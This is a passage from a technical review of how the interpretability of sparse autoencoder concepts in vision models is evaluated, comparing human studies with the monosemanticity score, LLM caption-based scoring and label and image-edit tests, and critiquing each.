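The middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some of their concepts stood for things like the narrow space between two objects or the point where lines converge. Concepts in the early layers often made sense only when people could see exactly which patch activated them. One early concept responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the whole corner fell inside a patch. This happens because the transformer architecture cuts the image into patches. A convolutional filter would usually detect the corner wherever it was.

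These ratings show whether people think they understand a concept, which is close to the confidence that Colin and colleagues found to be a poor guide. Still, people rated the examples without knowing which were SAE concepts, and the difference between SAE concepts and neurons was consistent.

### Scoring concepts by the similarity of their images

Human studies are too expensive to test every concept in a dictionary. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, and some SAEs have several times as many concepts. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that a computer can calculate.

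Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the monosemanticity score. The idea is that if a concept stands for one thing, the images that activate it should look alike. A separate model, usually DINOv2, measures the similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair of images. The score is the average similarity, weighted by how strongly both images activate the concept. With activations $a_n$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

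$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\ne m}a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\ne m}a_n a_m}$$

For example, if a concept fires fully on just two photographs, with a similarity of 0.9, it scores 0.9.

To compare the score with human judgment, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 strongest images for each of two units and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Across 1,000 such pairs, judged by 71 people, the majority's choice matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was about 56% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and more than 93% when they differed by at least 0.8.

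The 79% figure is based on the assumption that score differences are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, but most SAE concepts have low, similar scores. In the last layer of a Large CLIP, for example, most SAEs had an average score between 0.12 and 0.23, with a standard deviation under 0.2. For two randomly chosen concepts, the score will therefore often be little better than chance at predicting which one people prefer.

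The question was also only about similarity. A person could easily understand a concept such as motion blur, but it may fire on photographs of cars, birds and dancers, which would look different and so give it a low score. Very narrow concepts, however, score high. With the widest dictionaries, the best concept scored a perfect 1.00, which could mean that it fires on little more than copies of the same photograph.

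Pach and colleagues also used the score to argue that SAE concepts are much clearer than single neurons. Human ratings support that conclusion, but the score is poor evidence for it. An SAE concept is inactive on most images, so those images get no weight in the score. A raw neuron takes both positive and negative values, and after rescaling, ordinary images fall near the middle of the range. Every pair of images then counts, so the score approaches the average similarity of any two photographs. That would explain why all the raw neurons in CLIP scored about 0.01.

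The score also fails to reproduce one of the largest differences in the human results. When CLIP was used to measure similarity, SAE concepts from the last layer of a Large CLIP and of a somewhat larger SigLIP both averaged about 0.6. In the clicking task, CLIP scored more than eight points higher than SigLIP. The two studies used models of different sizes, and Pach and colleagues worked with one vector per image instead of patches, so the conflict isn't conclusive. But similarity among a concept's images clearly doesn't guarantee that people can find the concept in a new image.

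### Scoring concepts through captions

A more direct approach is to have a language model take the participant's place. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted such a test from research on language models:

1. Find the ten images that activate a concept most, and cut each into a 4 by 4 grid.
2. Have a captioning model describe every square.
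3. Give a language model the captions for five of these images, with the concept's activation in each square, and ask it what the concept is.
4. Give it the captions for the other five images and for five random ones, and have it predict the activation in each square from its own explanation.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

The language model explained one DINOv2 concept as green vegetation, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the true activations. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions as a control, the average score fell to about zero, so the score depends on what the captions contain.

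They also ran a survey in which people did the same two tasks with the actual images. It covered only two concepts, one for branches and one for water. Of 21 participants, 16 gave usable answers. Over 14 images, people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The true agreement could therefore range from very weak to strong, and results for two concepts that are easy to name are weak evidence about the difficult ones.

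The main experiment covered 27 configurations, combining three kinds of SAE, three models and three data sets. All the SAEs were accurate, with an $R^2$ between 0.89 and 0.99, but the average caption score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. These are the averages over the three data sets:

| SAE | Concepts active per patch | DINOv2 | Supervised transformer | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | about 50% | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
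| TopK | about 20% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The finding that an accurate SAE can be hard to interpret fits the human results, where SigLIP had the most accurate SAE and some of the least understandable concepts. But two of the SAEs behind this finding are hardly sparse. Of the 12,288 concepts in each dictionary, the L1 version uses about 6,000 for each patch and the TopK version about 2,500, compared with 38 in the study by Colin and colleagues. A patch token has at most 768 entries, so an SAE that can use thousands of concepts for each token can easily reconstruct it accurately without finding meaningful ones.

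The ranking of the models also changes with the SAE. The supervised transformer, whose concepts people understood best, has the lowest caption score with two of the three SAEs. With the only SAE that has normal sparsity, SigLIP comes last, roughly as in the human study, but DINOv2 comes first. The captions may be part of the reason. They describe textures, shapes and colours square by square, so the language model can't use them to identify a concept that depends on the arrangement of the whole picture.

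Chiaburu and colleagues found that most measures of SAE quality, including the monosemanticity score and the caption score, had little correlation with one another. They conclude that no single measure is enough, which may be right, but their comparison of these two scores has a technical problem. The formula that Pach and colleagues printed for the monosemanticity score divides by the number of image pairs instead of by the total weight. For a concept that fires fully on only two of 1,000 photographs, whose similarity is 0.9, this formula gives 0.0000018. It can't produce the values they report, so they presumably used the weighted average.

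Chiaburu and colleagues used the formula as printed and got scores between 0.0004 and 0.106. With this formula, a concept scores higher just by firing on more images, and the densest SAE did score highest and the sparsest lowest in all nine combinations of model and data set. The formula would also help explain why raw DINOv2 neurons scored higher than SAE concepts (0.060 against 0.050 in the final layer). On the caption score, SAE concepts did better than neurons (0.35 against 0.28), which agrees with the human ratings.

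### Checking concepts against labels and edited images

Researchers can reuse existing human labels instead of asking new participants. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) does this for CLIP and DINOv2, using CUB, which labels birds by attributes such as breast pattern, and COCO, which labels the objects in everyday scenes.

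If $Y$ is the set of images with a given label and $Z$ the set on which an SAE concept is active, the match between them is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,|Y\cap Z|}{|Y|+|Z|}$$

which is 1 when the two sets are identical. This resembles Network Dissection, except that it compares whole images instead of regions. An SAE may also split one labelled property into several concepts, so Klotz and colleagues allow up to three concepts to cover a label together. An image then counts if any of the three is active. This works when "dog" has split into several breeds. It doesn't work for "striped belly" if one concept stands for stripes and another for bellies, because a bird with striped wings and a plain belly would count too.

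A match can also arise by association. A concept for water might match the label "duck" because the two so often appear together. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a solid or a spotted breast, or a street with and without a car. They then checked whether the matching concepts switched on or off as they should. With $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ as the average change in the concepts for the added property and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ as the average change for the removed one, the score is

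$$\text{TAPAScore}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

If the "spotted" concept always switches on (+1) and the "solid" one always switches off (−1), the score is 2.

Klotz and colleagues tested which measures can detect a useless dictionary by calculating each one for trained SAEs, an untrained SAE with random weights, and random activations. Without training, the label match was clearly lower and the editing score was almost zero, but the monosemanticity score, averaged over all concepts, barely changed. One likely reason is that CLIP already places similar images close together, so even a random direction tends to select images that look somewhat alike. They acknowledge that Pach and colleagues designed the score for single concepts, but its average isn't useful for comparing models because it barely differs between trained and random dictionaries.

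Larger dictionaries usually matched the labels better, up to a point, but they didn't always respond better to edits. For TopK SAEs on the bird pictures, the match improved up to 2,048 concepts, while the editing score peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the editing score for most SAEs declined somewhere beyond 512 to 1,024 concepts. Matryoshka SAEs, however, kept improving up to 2,048. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

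This is a reason for caution about dictionaries with tens of thousands of concepts, but the best size probably depends on the data. The study used CUB and COCO, which are much smaller and less varied than ImageNet, and represented each image with one vector. A dictionary for all the patches in ImageNet would have to describe far more.

The labels limit what the test can measure, just as Broden limited Network Dissection. A concept for soft shadows may be clear to a person, but the test can't match it to a label if nobody labelled shadows. The SAEs also fail to separate some properties that people can name into individual concepts. A simple linear classifier trained on CLIP's output predicted the bird attributes much better than any SAE concept did, so CLIP does contain information about them.
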